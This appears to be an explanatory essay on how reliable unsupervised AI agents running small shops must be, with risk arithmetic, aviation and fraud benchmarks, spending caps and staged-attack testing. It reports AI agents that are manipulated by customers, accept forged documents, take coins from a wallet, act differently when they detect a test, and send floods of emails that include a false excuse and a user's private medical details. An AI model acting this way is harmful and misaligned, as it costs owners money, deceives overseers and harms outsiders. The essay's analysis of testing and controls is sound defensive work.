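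The safety score is 1 minus the chance of a violation times its average severity. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An agent that commits one high-severity violation in 100 attempts scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. An agent that commits four low-severity violations in 100 attempts gets the same score, 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, but an owner would not consider the two equally safe. The severity scale also stops at 1, so a wrong $500 refund and a wrong $50,000 refund would count the same if the judge rated both as high-severity.

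The overall reliability score averages only the other three groups. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out and treat it as a hard constraint, so that a model cannot make up for worse safety with improvements elsewhere. If safety were a fourth equal part of the score, one catastrophic violation in every 100 attempts would lower the score by only 0.0025, and a slightly better response to reworded instructions would more than offset that.

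### What improved and what didn't

Overall reliability rose only slightly over the 24 months, much less than accuracy. It improved moderately in the airline test and barely at all on GAIA. The study suggests that the airline tasks may be easier to do consistently because they are more structured. If so, the result is more encouraging for running vending machines than for running a business that has to find its own customers.

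Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a more capable model can approach a task in more ways. Most models handled tool failures and changed formats well, but some did worse when a user phrased the same request differently. At a shop, whether a customer gets a refund could depend on how they word the email.

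Agents got better at estimating how often they are right, but improved less steadily at identifying which of their answers are wrong. In the airline test, confidence became a better guide to success in recent models, but on GAIA it didn't, and in some of the newest models it got worse. Identifying specific errors would matter more for running a shop unsupervised, since an agent that correctly estimates it is wrong 5% of the time still has to work out which payment to hold back.

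The safety results are the most encouraging. In the airline test, the study checked for unauthorised changes, wrong transaction amounts, missing identity checks and successful attempts by customers to get around policy. Recent models committed these violations much less often, and the most capable model from each developer did best. Most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds, which cost a shop money, remained the most common violation for every model.

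These findings have some limits besides the small number of tasks. The judge was a language model, which can miss violations or report ones that didn't happen. The study used one scaffold per benchmark, and Project Vend suggests that a better scaffold can change an agent's results a lot. Turning off randomness may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. The models tested are older than the ones that now lead Vending-Bench 2.

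### Does enough capability bring reliability with it?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate measures unless an agent is perfectly accurate, because greater capability short of that does not necessarily bring reliability.

The objection is stronger than they allow. Outcome consistency can never be lower than (2a − 1)², where a is the agent's average accuracy. At 80% accuracy this minimum is 0.36, so an agent can still be erratic. The minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%, so models that approach perfect accuracy on a set of tasks must also become consistent on those tasks. The fall in violations among the most capable models also fits the objection.

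But an agent with 99% accuracy and a consistency of 0.96 still fails once in 100 attempts. If every failure were a $3,000 error, that would be 60 times the invented shop's break-even rate. Whether the shop survives depends on which errors make up the remaining 1%, and neither accuracy nor consistency measures that. A model might make only cheap errors by then, or it might still fail on strange cases that nobody thought to train it on.

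METR's measurements give a sense of the distance between usual and dependable performance. For each model, METR estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time, and a shorter length that it completes 80% of the time. (The lengths are how long the tasks take a skilled person.) With a constant failure rate, which Ord found to fit earlier METR data, the 80% length is about a third of the 50% length:

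ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32

An agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks would then complete 80% of tasks of a little over three hours, and 99% of tasks of about nine minutes. If the failure rate falls as a task goes on, the gaps between these task lengths are wider, because more failures come early.

This partly supports both sides. If the curve keeps its shape as models improve, the task length at each success rate grows by the same factor. If an agent's 50% length rose from ten hours to a hundred, its 99% length would rise from nine minutes to about an hour and a half. Dependable performance would improve as fast as usual performance, but an owner who judged the agent by the tasks it usually completes would greatly overestimate what it could do unsupervised.

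Some errors may also have little to do with capability. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's problems came from its training to be helpful, which led it to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. A more capable model with the same tendency would be better at calculating the cost of a discount but might still grant it. Better training could presumably correct this tendency, but owners can't count on each more capable model having that correction.

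### Errors that someone tries to cause

Rabanser and colleagues measure how agents cope with ordinary variation and accidental faults, and exclude deliberate attacks. Their simulated customers may push for an exception to the rules, but nobody forges documents or searches for a message that will make the agent fail.

This is a reasonable choice for a study of reliability, but it leaves out a large part of a shop's worst case. The Wall Street Journal's reporters and the people who impersonated Andon Labs staff were all looking for a weakness, and an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a manipulative message succeeds only 1% of the time, and each attempt is independent. Someone who sends 140 messages, roughly the number one reporter needed to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine, would succeed at least once with a probability of

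1 − 0.99^140 = 76%

A real attacker's attempts are not independent, because the attacker learns from each reply what to try next. An agent could also become more suspicious after the first few attempts, or its operator could block the sender.

Vending-Bench 2 includes hostile suppliers, and results suggest that the leading models now handle them fairly well. But Andon Labs designed these suppliers in advance. Real fraudsters would adapt to whichever model runs the most shops, and a method that works on one of its shops would probably work on the others.

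## How reliable must an unsupervised agent be, and how could that be shown?

A small shop can tolerate far more errors than an airliner. If the agent can lose only its owner's money, a reasonable standard is an error rate well below break-even, with enough capital to survive some bad luck. It is hard to show that an agent meets even this standard. The invented shop breaks even at one $3,000 error in 6,000 decisions, and its operator would need about 18 months without an error to be fairly confident that the agent errs less often than that.

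An owner might also set a fixed limit on failures, as in aviation, or require the agent to match a competent human manager at equal or lower cost. The three standards allow very different error rates, partly because they protect different people.

### A fixed failure limit

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator to makers of large aircraft, sets lower probability limits for more harmful failures. A catastrophic failure, which usually destroys the aircraft and kills several people, should have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The limit is about one in 10 million for a failure that seriously injures or kills a few people, and about one in 100,000 for one that causes physical distress and possibly injuries. There is no limit for failures that don't affect safety.

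Aviation's limit of one in a billion was set by comparison with past accident rates. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, faults in aircraft systems accounted for about four accidents per 10 million flight hours. The target was less than one, and dividing that among roughly 100 failures that could each cause a fatal accident gives a limit for each failure of one in a billion per flight hour.

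If the shop's agent made its $3,000 error only once in a billion decisions, it would make that error about once in 83,000 years. That standard is almost 170,000 times stricter than break-even, but the owner would gain very little from it. At one error in 60,000 decisions, errors cost only $50 a month on average, so even a perfect agent couldn't save more than that. An extra 5 cents per decision in running costs would cancel the saving.

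Industrial safety standards use a less extreme number. Rabanser and colleagues give the requirement for SIL 4, the strictest level in a widely used industrial standard, as a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. If this limit applied to each decision, the shop could expect at most about one error every eight years, at an average cost of $30 a month. The shop could afford that, but the limit isn't based on the shop's circumstances.

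A snack shop doesn't need the failure limit used in aviation because its usual failures are much less serious and easier to recover from. Nobody can undo a plane crash, and passengers can't practically inspect the aircraft. The shop's owner chose to risk the money, can check the accounts, and can earn back a lost $3,000 in six months of error-free trading. Sometimes the bank or the supplier returns the payment.

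However, a snack shop can also hurt people. If the agent lists a nut bar as nut-free, a customer could die. That decision needs a much stricter limit than an ordinary purchase, even if both earn 50 cents. The FAA's approach handles this well because it sets a limit for each kind of failure rather than for the aircraft as a whole. By the same logic, a $3,000 loss that harms nobody would have no aviation-style limit.

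The FAA also tells designers to assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however unlikely, and to make sure that no such failure is catastrophic. If we count ruin as catastrophic, a shop with $2,000 doesn't meet this condition, because one $3,000 error would ruin it. A little over $3,000 would be enough, as long as no error costs more than $3,000.

Numbers like one in a billion make sense for shops only when the same agent runs many of them and an error should never happen in any. The FAA applies a similar standard to aircraft, describing a catastrophic failure as acceptable only if nobody expects it to happen during the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type. If the same agent runs 10,000 shops for ten years and makes 1.2 billion decisions in total, such an error has to be rarer than one in 1.2 billion decisions. That target would be sensible for fatal labelling errors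 but very wasteful for overpaid invoices.

### Break-even with enough capital

An error rate below break-even keeps the shop profitable on average, but the shop also needs enough money to survive an early error. The Cramér–Lundberg formula introduced earlier gives the capital needed to limit the chance of eventual ruin to 5%. The figures assume losses average $3,000 and follow an exponential distribution.

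| Error rate per decision | Average monthly profit | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6,000 | $0 | No amount is enough |
| 1 in 12,000 | $250 | $13,800 |
| 1 in 24,000 | $375 | $6,400 |
| 1 in 60,000 | $450 | $2,300 |

The owner can therefore compensate for a less reliable agent by holding more capital in reserve. Reducing the error rate from 1 in 12,000 decisions to 1 in 60,000 raises profit by $200 a month and reduces the required reserve by about $11,500. Heavy-tailed losses would require much larger reserves.

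This standard mainly protects the owner. The capital requirement also protects suppliers, employees and customers, because a business that stays solvent can pay what it owes. It doesn't protect against harm that never shows up in the shop's accounts. Quinn's unsolicited invoices, for example, hadn't cost its operator anything when people stopped them.

Counting harm to other people as part of the loss from an error would lower the break-even rate. For acts like billing people for work they never ordered, a simple ban is probably better, since otherwise an agent that earned enough could keep doing it and still make a profit.

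### Parity with a human manager

To see what Anthropic's argument about matching people at lower cost means for the shop, suppose that a human manager makes an error costing L dollars with probability h per decision. The agent costs S dollars a month less, and either of them makes N decisions a month. The owner does equally well with both if the agent's error rate is

p = h + S / (N × L)

Say the human manager makes the $3,000 error once in 12,000 decisions and costs $500 a month more than the agent. Then

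p = 1/12,000 + $500 / (1,000 × $3,000) = 1/4,000

So the agent can make three times as many errors as the human manager and the shop will do just as well financially. But at that rate, one error in 4,000 decisions, the shop would lose $250 a month. It would lose the same amount with the human manager, whose higher cost uses up the entire margin before any errors. An owner can use parity to choose between managers, but not to decide whether the shop is worth opening.

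Parity also protects other people less than it seems to. The owner keeps the $500 saving, while a supplier whose invoice goes unpaid may bear part of the cost of the extra errors. To protect everyone, parity would have to require the agent to harm outsiders no more often than the human manager does, however much it saves the owner.

### How much human errors and fraud cost

Parity depends on h, the human error rate, and the best-known data on costly misconduct don't include it. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members every two years about frauds that people commit against their own employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories:

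- The median loss was $104,000, and the average was $1,457,000.
- At organisations with fewer than 100 employees the median was $126,000, and in retail it was $59,000.
- The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

At $500 a month, the invented shop would take almost ten years to earn $59,000, though a shop that small might not have that much to steal.

The average loss is 14 times the median, even though ACFE capped the most extreme 2.5% of losses at each end before calculating it. With an exponential distribution, the average would be about 1.4 times the median. So losses from human fraud look strongly heavy-tailed, and the concern that one enormous loss could dominate all the others applies to human managers too.

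These figures overstate the usual size of a fraud, because each examiner reported only the largest case they had investigated in the period. They also don't show how often fraud occurs, since the survey didn't count the businesses or decisions where nothing went wrong. ACFE's members estimate that organisations lose 5% of revenue to fraud each year. If the invented shop had sales of $10,000 a month, that would be $500, its entire monthly profit before errors. But the 5% is an estimate by people who investigate fraud for a living rather than a measurement.

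Agents and people are hard to compare on fraud. Occupational fraud means using one's job for personal enrichment, and an agent has no obvious use for stolen money. An agent might avoid most of these losses and still be easier for outsiders to deceive, a risk the ACFE survey doesn't cover. Owners also can't assume that an agent will never steal, since the OpenAI research model took coins from someone else's wallet to finish its task.

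Business survival is easier to measure. *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026), from the US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, reports that an average of about 68% of new business locations with employees survived for two years, 49% for five and 34% for ten, based on data from 1994 to 2022. The first year is often the hardest. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that about a fifth of the private-sector establishments that opened in the year to March 2013 had closed a year later.

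The invented shop with $2,000 of capital and one error in 12,000 decisions has about a 36% chance of ever being ruined. That figure includes only one cause of failure, so it is not directly comparable to the two-thirds chance of a real shop closing within ten years. Real shops also close because they have too few customers or the rent goes up, and some close without failing, for example because the owner retires.

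People also make expensive mistakes. On 6 February 2026, an employee of Bithumb, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, entered promotional rewards in bitcoin instead of won. Lee (2026) reports in *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* that 249 users received a total of about 620,000 bitcoins. The National's *Bitcoin blunder* (2026) puts their value at $40 billion and the intended payout at about $423. The company took 20 minutes to notice the mistake.

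As with the vending agent's $1 Cybertruck, the amount at stake was much larger than the loss. The bitcoins existed only as entries in Bithumb's database, and the exchange took back 99.7% of them the same day, but users had already sold 1,788. The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades* reported a few days later that 125 of these were still missing, worth about $8 million at the same price. Bithumb also paid about $1.6 million in compensation, nearly 3,800 times what it had meant to give away.

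The mistake was similar to Lobstar Wilde's, but Bithumb could reverse most of it because the money hadn't left its own books.

### The supervision behind human managers

The Bithumb payout went through on a single approval, and the system didn't check whether the exchange owned that many bitcoins. Bithumb later said it would require at least two approvals for such payments and check the amounts against its holdings, so it evidently didn't expect more careful employees alone to solve the problem.

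Most employees who handle a company's money work under controls of this kind. In ACFE's survey, 83% of organisations had external audits, 80% had an internal audit department, and 71% had managers who reviewed the work. The median fraud loss was $84,000 with management review and $186,000 without it. With surprise audits, the median loss was $74,000 rather than $149,000, and the fraud lasted 8 months before detection rather than 16. Organisations with better controls probably differ in other ways too, so the controls may not have caused all of these differences.

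An unsupervised agent has none of this help. If review does halve the losses that a human manager causes, an agent without review can cause only about half the losses that manager would cause alone if it is to match the usual arrangement, a standard few employees have to meet. The fair comparison for an owner is between a human manager with the usual controls, including their cost, and an agent without them.

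Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds in the survey, and more than half of those tips came from employees. A shop with two clerks and no human manager has fewer people who could notice something odd in the accounts, though customers and suppliers can still complain.

The closest human equivalent to an unsupervised agent is an owner who runs a shop alone. Nobody approves the owner's purchases, and many such owners presumably make bad ones. But an owner who buys badly loses their own savings, which is a strong reason to be careful. An agent has no savings to lose, though it may have an instruction to avoid bankruptcy.

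Another argument for human managers is that employers can dismiss or sue them. In the ACFE cases, employers dismissed 68% of the perpetrators and filed civil lawsuits in 25% of cases. They won or settled 82% of those lawsuits, yet 56% of all the organisations recovered nothing and only 15% recovered everything. The threat of legal action, including prison, may still deter people from stealing, but the survey can't measure this because it covers only frauds that took place.

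An owner can dismiss an agent too, by switching to another model. This only helps if the owner notices the problem, and switching to another copy of the same model changes nothing. An owner can't sue the agent, and would have to find a claim against the operator or the developer.

The law can also help a business recover a mistaken payment. In August 2020, Citigroup meant to send Revlon's lenders $7.8 million in interest but instead paid off the $894 million loan. Some lenders returned the money, but ten asset managers did not. Two years later a US appeals court ruled that the bank could recoup about $500 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022). A business run by an agent might well have a similar claim, but someone has to pursue it, and for a $3,000 payment the lawyers could easily cost more than the shop would get back.

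The most serious difference is that many agents can make the same error at once because they share a model or a weakness. This is called a correlated failure. After its first shop trial, Anthropic warned that agents built on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons.

Suppose 10,000 shops each lose $3,000 to an error once a year. If the errors are independent, about 830 shops make one each month and together lose $2.5 million. If a single trick works on all the shops in the same week, they lose $30 million that week. The yearly total is the same, and so is the risk to someone who owns one shop, but losing it all at once matters a great deal to a chain that owns all the shops or a wholesaler that supplies them on credit.

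People also repeat each other's mistakes, but usually not at the same time. In 2018, eight years before Bithumb's error, an employee at the South Korean broker Samsung Securities entered a dividend as 1,000 shares instead of 1,000 won per share, and the company credited staff with 2.8 billion shares that didn't exist. Bithumb evidently hadn't learned enough from that mistake. A developer who finds a weakness in a model, however, can correct it in every shop at once.

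### The rule of three

Whichever standard an owner chooses, someone has to show that the agent meets it. The obvious method is to count the agent's errors while it trades, but good agents make so few serious errors that the operator may have to draw a conclusion from a record that contains none.

Suppose an agent has made n decisions without the error, and each one independently had the same probability p of going wrong. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. We want the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with this record. By convention, this is the rate at which an agent would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

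(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Cook (2010) derives in the same way in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*. Doctors use it for rare complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have done a procedure more than 30 times without a disaster. After 100 operations without a death, for example, the death rate could still be as high as 3%.

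For the invented shop, 3/n has to be no more than 1/6,000, so n is 18,000. At 1,000 decisions a month, that takes 18 months. Stricter standards take proportionally longer:

| Error rate to rule out | Clean decisions needed | Time with one shop | Time with 100 shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6,000 | 18,000 | 18 months | 5 to 6 days |
| 1 in 12,000 | 36,000 | 3 years | 11 days |
| 1 in 60,000 | 180,000 | 15 years | 8 weeks |
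| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 25 years | 3 months |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 250,000 years | 2,500 years |

Even the 18-month result shows only that the shop probably doesn't lose money on average. An owner with $2,300 of capital who wants at most a 5% chance of ruin needs an agent with an error rate of at most 1 in 60,000, and demonstrating that rate with one shop would take 15 years.

The test also rejects many good agents. An agent that makes one error in 12,000 decisions would earn the shop $250 a month, but it has only a 22% chance of making 18,000 decisions without an error. An agent that makes one error in 60,000 has a 74% chance. If the agent makes exactly one error during the test, the operator needs a record of about 28,500 decisions to support the same conclusion.

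Clean records can also mislead if owners hear only about the successful trials. If 100 operators each test an agent whose true error rate is 1 in 6,000, about five will get through 18 months without an error, and those five have the most reason to publish their results.

Testing an agent in many shops at once saves time, but observing a hundred shops for six days doesn't show how the agent behaves after a year, when its notes have grown long and some of its old commitments are due. The shops may also all face the same suppliers and the same news that week, so their results may not be independent.

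Aircraft makers combine parts that fail independently, because they could never show a rate of one failure in a billion hours by waiting for failures. Two parts that each fail about once in 32,000 hours will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours, and a maker can realistically test each part for long enough to show its failure rate. The FAA still says that calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a failure is this improbable, because the inputs are too uncertain. It also expects engineering judgement and a justification of the assumptions.

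In principle, an operator could do the same by having one agent check another. But the two would have to fail independently, unlike Anthropic's AI shopkeeper and AI chief executive.

### How a clean record can mislead

The rule of three holds only under conditions that a shop can easily violate. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, lists them as independent events, only two possible outcomes, and a constant probability.

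Model updates change the probability of an error and can also change the kind of error, as happened with the Stockholm café's orders. If an operator replaces the model every six months, no version makes more than 6,000 decisions in one shop. Even 6,000 decisions without an error would rule out only error rates above 1 in 2,000, and at that rate the shop would lose $1,000 a month. The operator could keep the old model to avoid restarting the count, but would miss any improvements, including fixes for known weaknesses.

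Some of the old model's record may apply to the new one if the two are similar. How much is a matter of judgement, and an operator who has already paid for the upgrade may count too much of it.

Customers can raise the error rate even when the model stays the same. Only a few colleagues used the machine in the first days of The Wall Street Journal's trial, so a clean record from those days would not have helped predict what the whole group could do. Once one customer finds a way to cause an error, others can copy it, and an error that had never happened may start happening every day.

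Decisions can also depend on one another. Suppose each entry in the agent's notes determines ten decisions, so that the ten are either all right or all wrong. Then 18,000 clean decisions amount to only 1,800 independent trials. The upper bound on the error rate rises from 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 600, and at that rate the shop would lose $4,500 a month.

Losses of a size not yet seen are perhaps the hardest problem, because the rule limits how often an error happens but not how much it costs. After 18,000 clean decisions, an operator can be fairly confident that a $30,000 error also occurs less than once in 6,000 decisions. But at that rate, such errors could cost an average of $5 per decision, ten times the shop's margin. To show that $30,000 errors are rare enough to break even, the operator would need 180,000 clean decisions, which would take 15 years. For $300,000 errors, it would take 150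 years. Trials that long aren't practical, so the operator needs some other reason to believe that such a loss can't happen.

A decision that seems clean may also contain a mistake nobody has found yet. The typical fraud in the ACFE survey ran for 12 months before anyone found it. If an agent's worst mistakes take as long to come to light, an 18-month trial would reveal only those made in its first six months. An unsupervised agent also keeps the records that might contain the evidence.

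### Trials designed to provoke errors

An operator can learn much faster by staging the situations in which errors are likely. Suppose that two of the shop's 1,000 monthly decisions involve a serious attempt at fraud, and that the $3,000 error happens only in those decisions. The shop breaks even at one error in six months, or one successful fraud in every 12 attempts. By the rule of three, the agent has to withstand 36 staged attempts in a row to show that it does better. It has to withstand 360 to show a rate equivalent to 1 error in 60,000 decisions. A small team could probably stage 360 attempts in a week or two, while ordinary trading would take 15 years to produce that many.

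The same approach works for accidental faults. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail 20% of the time. If a shop's payment system normally fails once in 1,000 uses, a test at that rate produces 200 times as many failures in the same number of uses. If an agent tends to pay an invoice twice when the confirmation message is lost, testers would soon see it.

The time saved depends on a guess about how often real attacks will occur. If the shop faces 50 attempts a month instead of two, the agent can let through at most one in 300, and the operator must see it stop 900 in a row to show that it is this reliable. The number of attacks also depends on the agent's performance, because an agent known for giving things away will attract more of them.

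The staged attempts also have to be as varied and inventive as the real ones. If the team sends 36 versions of the same forged invoice, they amount to little more than one test. Human testers, such as the Fortune journalists who tried to break Vendo, are more useful than a fixed list of attempts because they can change their approach after each refusal. Criminals would have more time and a stronger financial motive than the journalists did.

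Provoked errors can also help the operator estimate how large losses could get. In a copy of the shop with fake money, the operator can let an error run for a simulated month, without anyone stepping in, and see whether the agent loses $3,000 or keeps paying the same fraudster. This won't uncover every possible loss, but it could reveal some much larger than any in the shop's records.

These tests are also cheap enough to repeat after every model update. An operator could test the old and new models on the same attacks and a sample of the shop's past decisions, then look closely at every case where the models differ. If the new model fails an attack that the old one withstands, the operator can keep the old model for now.

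Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in the vending simulation. An agent that is unusually suspicious during a test would look safer than it is. The operator can make this less likely by hiding staged attacks among a working shop's ordinary messages, with someone ready to cancel any payment that goes through. While that person is there, though, the shop is not running unsupervised.

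## Can spending limits and automatic checks cap the loss?

An operator who can't show that an agent almost never makes a $3,000 error can try to limit how much each error loses. If the bank declines any payment above $200, a fake supplier who fools the agent once gets at most $200. The business still counts as unsupervised, because a person sets the limit in advance and nobody reviews individual decisions. Such limits work well for money that leaves through a card or bank account, but they do much less about promises the agent makes and very little about harm to outsiders.

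### The break-even rate with a $200 cap

Each decision in the invented shop earns 50 cents. If no error can cost more than $200, the break-even error rate becomes

p = m / L = $0.50 / $200 = 1 / 400

Without the cap it was 1 in 6,000. The 99.9% agent, which makes about one error a month, now earns the shop money:

| Most that one error can cost | Break-even error rate | Average monthly profit with the 99.9% agent |
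|---|---|---|
| $3,000 (no cap) | 1 in 6,000 | −$2,500 |
| $1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | −$500 |
| $500 | 1 in 1,000 | $0 |
| $200 | 1 in 400 | $300 |
| $50 | 1 in 100 | $450 |

The cap also nearly removes the risk of ruin. If the shop opens with $2,000 and every error costs exactly $200, the chance that it ever runs out of money is below one in 10 million under the Cramér–Lundberg model. Without the cap, an agent twelve times as reliable, which errs once in 12,000 decisions, has about a 30% chance of ruining the same shop and earns it slightly less than the capped agent does.

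A spending limit also makes it easier to show that an agent is good enough. By the rule of three, an operator needs 1,200 decisions without an error to rule out an error rate of 1 in 400, which takes about five weeks instead of 18 months. And the operator no longer has to worry about payments larger than any seen so far, because the bank would decline them.

All of this assumes that each error leads to only one payment. If the agent trusts the fake supplier and pays $200 every day, the shop loses $3,000 in 15 days. A monthly limit on total spending would not prevent this. If the shop buys $5,000 of stock a month, a lower limit would leave it short of stock, and a $5,000 limit would still allow the $3,000 loss. The operator also needs a limit for each supplier.

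Small orders can also cost more. If the cap makes the shop miss bulk discounts and pay 5% more for stock, it loses $250 a month, and the break-even rate moves to one error in 800 decisions. The 99.9% agent still makes about $50 a month, compared with a $2,500 loss without the cap. But for an agent that errs once in 60,000 decisions, uncapped errors cost only $50 a month on average, so paying $250 a month to limit them makes sense only if the owner couldn't survive one.

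### Payment cards for agents

Companies already sell such limits. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes payment cards for AI agents and lists buying inventory to resell as a common use. An operator can cap spending per purchase and per period, restrict a card to certain types of business, or issue a card that works only once. Stripe can also send every attempted purchase to the operator's software, which by default has two seconds to approve or decline it. That software can compare the seller and price with the order the agent was supposed to place.

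A spending limit is reliable only if the agent can't change it. *Agent cards*, a help page from Mercury, a company that offers business accounts, says that only a person can create an agent card, raise its limit or unfreeze it. Mercury holds the business responsible for what the agent buys, as it would for an employee's purchases, but the business can still dispute a charge.

The default limits are too high for a small shop. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, a new card has a limit of $500 a day unless the operator chooses another, and no single purchase can exceed $10,000. For the invented shop, $500 is one month's profit and $10,000 is twenty months' profit. Sellers can also add tips or fees later that push the total over the limit. An operator who wants errors to cost at most $200 should probably set the limit somewhat below that.

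A business can recover some bad payments if it notices them in time. Stripe suggests that an agent compare the amount it authorised with the amount the seller charged, and gives the example of a $75 purchase that settles at $92. The business must submit a dispute within 110 days after the charge clears. The frauds in the ACFE survey typically went unnoticed for much longer than that, so an automatic comparison is much more useful than an occasional look at the accounts.

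### Controls on prices, suppliers and timing

Card limits don't affect what the shop charges. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and other agents agreed to sell laptops for $5 and gave away a PlayStation. A price floor would block such sales by having the checkout program reject any price below what the shop paid for the item. The program should also refuse to sell anything with no recorded cost, such as a Cybertruck.

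The price floor has to be in the checkout program rather than in the agent's instructions. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists giving discounts as a common mistake among its agents, even when their instructions explicitly forbade it.

Taking payment before ordering an item protects the shop from customers who change their minds. Otherwise, if someone requests an $80 cube and then doesn't want it, the shop has to find another buyer. Prepayment doesn't help when the price is wrong, since the Happy Hour customers would still have paid their $1 in advance.

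A list of approved suppliers would stop the payment to the fake one, as long as the agent can't add names to the list. But the shop couldn't buy from a new supplier until a person added them, which is awkward for a shop that takes special requests. As a compromise, the software could allow a first order of up to $50 from a new supplier and raise the limit once the goods arrive.

A cooling-off period delays unusual decisions, such as a very large order or a price cut of more than half, by a day so that a person can review them. If nobody is supervising, the delay helps only if something else happens in the meantime, such as the supplier failing to confirm the order or the agent rereading its decision without the conversation that led to it. Lobstar Wilde could well have noticed on a second look that it was about to send 52 million coins. The Wall Street Journal's two agents, however, discussed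 the forged board papers for some time and accepted them anyway.

The simplest control is to keep little money in the agent's account. If the account never holds more than $600, no single mistake can cost more than $600 in cash, and the invented shop breaks even at one such error in 1,200 decisions. Automatic refills weaken this limit, because the same mistake could empty the account again. In Make Me a Million-Bench, Andon Labs gave each online business a separate $1,000. A model with a single $5,000 account for its five businesses could have spent far more on one failing idea. But no business ran out of money in the 77 hours, so the trial's short length probably limited losses as much as the separate accounts did.

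### Losses that a cap misses

Small losses can add up without any of them reaching a limit. If the agent gives a $10 discount on 60 sales a month, the shop loses $600, more than its entire profit. The operator could limit total discounts, or have the software close the shop when its balance falls by a set amount. Closing the shop caps the loss, but someone then has to decide whether to reopen it.

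The cost of running the model may also fall outside the cap. In the trial by Bottleneck Labs, that cost was nearly eight times what the agents spent from their accounts. A spending limit would not have prevented the unsolicited invoices in that trial either.

Promises are a larger gap in spending limits, because the agent spends nothing when it makes them. A payment limit would have stopped the Happy Hour agent only when it tried to buy the goods, after customers had already received their confirmations.

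The operator can limit promises too. The checkout program could keep a running total of what it would cost to fill every open order and redeem all outstanding credit, and block new orders and credit once the total reached $200. This covers only promises made through the checkout. If the agent guarantees a delivery date or agrees to a lease by email, another language model has to recognise the promise before software can block it.

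Harm to outsiders may never appear in the accounts. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026) describes a test in which six assistants tried to recover £350 for a train ticket after the 28-day deadline for claims. The assistants could read the live web, but simulated recipients answered all their messages. Over 15 simulated days, Grok 4.7 sent 187 emails, including 50 to the office of the user's member of parliament and 18 to local councillors. Claude Fable 5.1 told five organisations about the user's mother's illness and falsely blamed it for the late claim. Three assistants threatened to go to court.

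If each of Grok's emails had taken a real person five minutes to deal with, together they would have taken almost 16 hours, over a sum of £350. A shop's agent might behave the same way towards a supplier who refuses a refund, and none of those emails would count towards a spending cap. Limiting the number of messages to each recipient would reduce the nuisance, but one email containing a false statement or someone's private medical details could still get through.

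### Procedures and the AI chief executive in Project Vend

In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic tried both fixed procedures and an AI manager, and the procedures worked much better. Anthropic counts the required check of prices and delivery times among its most effective changes, even though it was only a prompt instruction that Claudius could in principle have ignored. The check suited the mistake it was meant to prevent, which came from carelessness rather than from a customer's lies. Against a customer who tries to talk the agent out of its rules, an instruction is presumably much weaker than a program that rejects the sale.

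Anthropic compares these procedures to bureaucracy, which gives employees an institutional memory that helps them avoid common mistakes. Such a memory seems especially useful for an agent that forgets its own rules, as Luna did with its attendance policy. Anthropic kept adjusting the models, tools and prompts throughout the phase, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

The AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, was supposed to put pressure on Claudius to perform, and could set goals such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. In one message, it announced that all financial decisions required its approval and that no price could fall below a 50% margin. It also calculated that the shop was $12,287.25 short of its revenue target, but the other figures in the message give a gap of $12,350.80, an error a spreadsheet would have avoided.

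Seymour didn't enforce its own discipline, and approved about eight in nine requests for lenient treatment. It also replaced many discounts with refunds, which usually cost more because the shop gives up the whole payment. Anthropic published only the percentages, so the amounts in this example are invented. Suppose the shop had been giving 100 discounts of $2 and 20 refunds of $10 each month, at a cost of $400. If discounts fell 80% and refunds tripled, as they did under Seymour, it would give 20 discounts and 60 refunds, at a cost of $640. An operator who measured only discounts would think Seymour was a success. A useful limit would cover the combined cost of discounts, refunds, credits and free items.

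Another agent, Clothius, did better. It designed T-shirts, hats and other merchandise, and many of the items sold at a decent profit. Anthropic thinks this was partly because Clothius and Claudius had clearly separate jobs, which left Claudius to concentrate on food and drinks. Seymour's job, by contrast, was to judge decisions that Claudius had already got wrong.

### Why a second copy shares the first one's blind spots

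Two copies of a model have the same training, so they tend to share gaps in knowledge and a tendency to please people. If one copy hasn't learned that onion futures are illegal, the other hasn't either, and a forged letter that looks genuine to one will probably look genuine to both. A second copy can still catch some errors, because it has different instructions and hasn't just exchanged 140 messages with a persuasive customer.

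A checker's value depends on how often it misses errors that the first agent has already made. Suppose the shop's agent makes the $3,000 error once in 1,000 decisions, with no cap. A checker that misses 10% of these errors reduces the rate to 1 in 10,000, and the shop earns $200 a month. If the checker misses half of them because it shares the agent's blind spots, the rate is 1 in 2,000, and the shop loses $1,000 a month.

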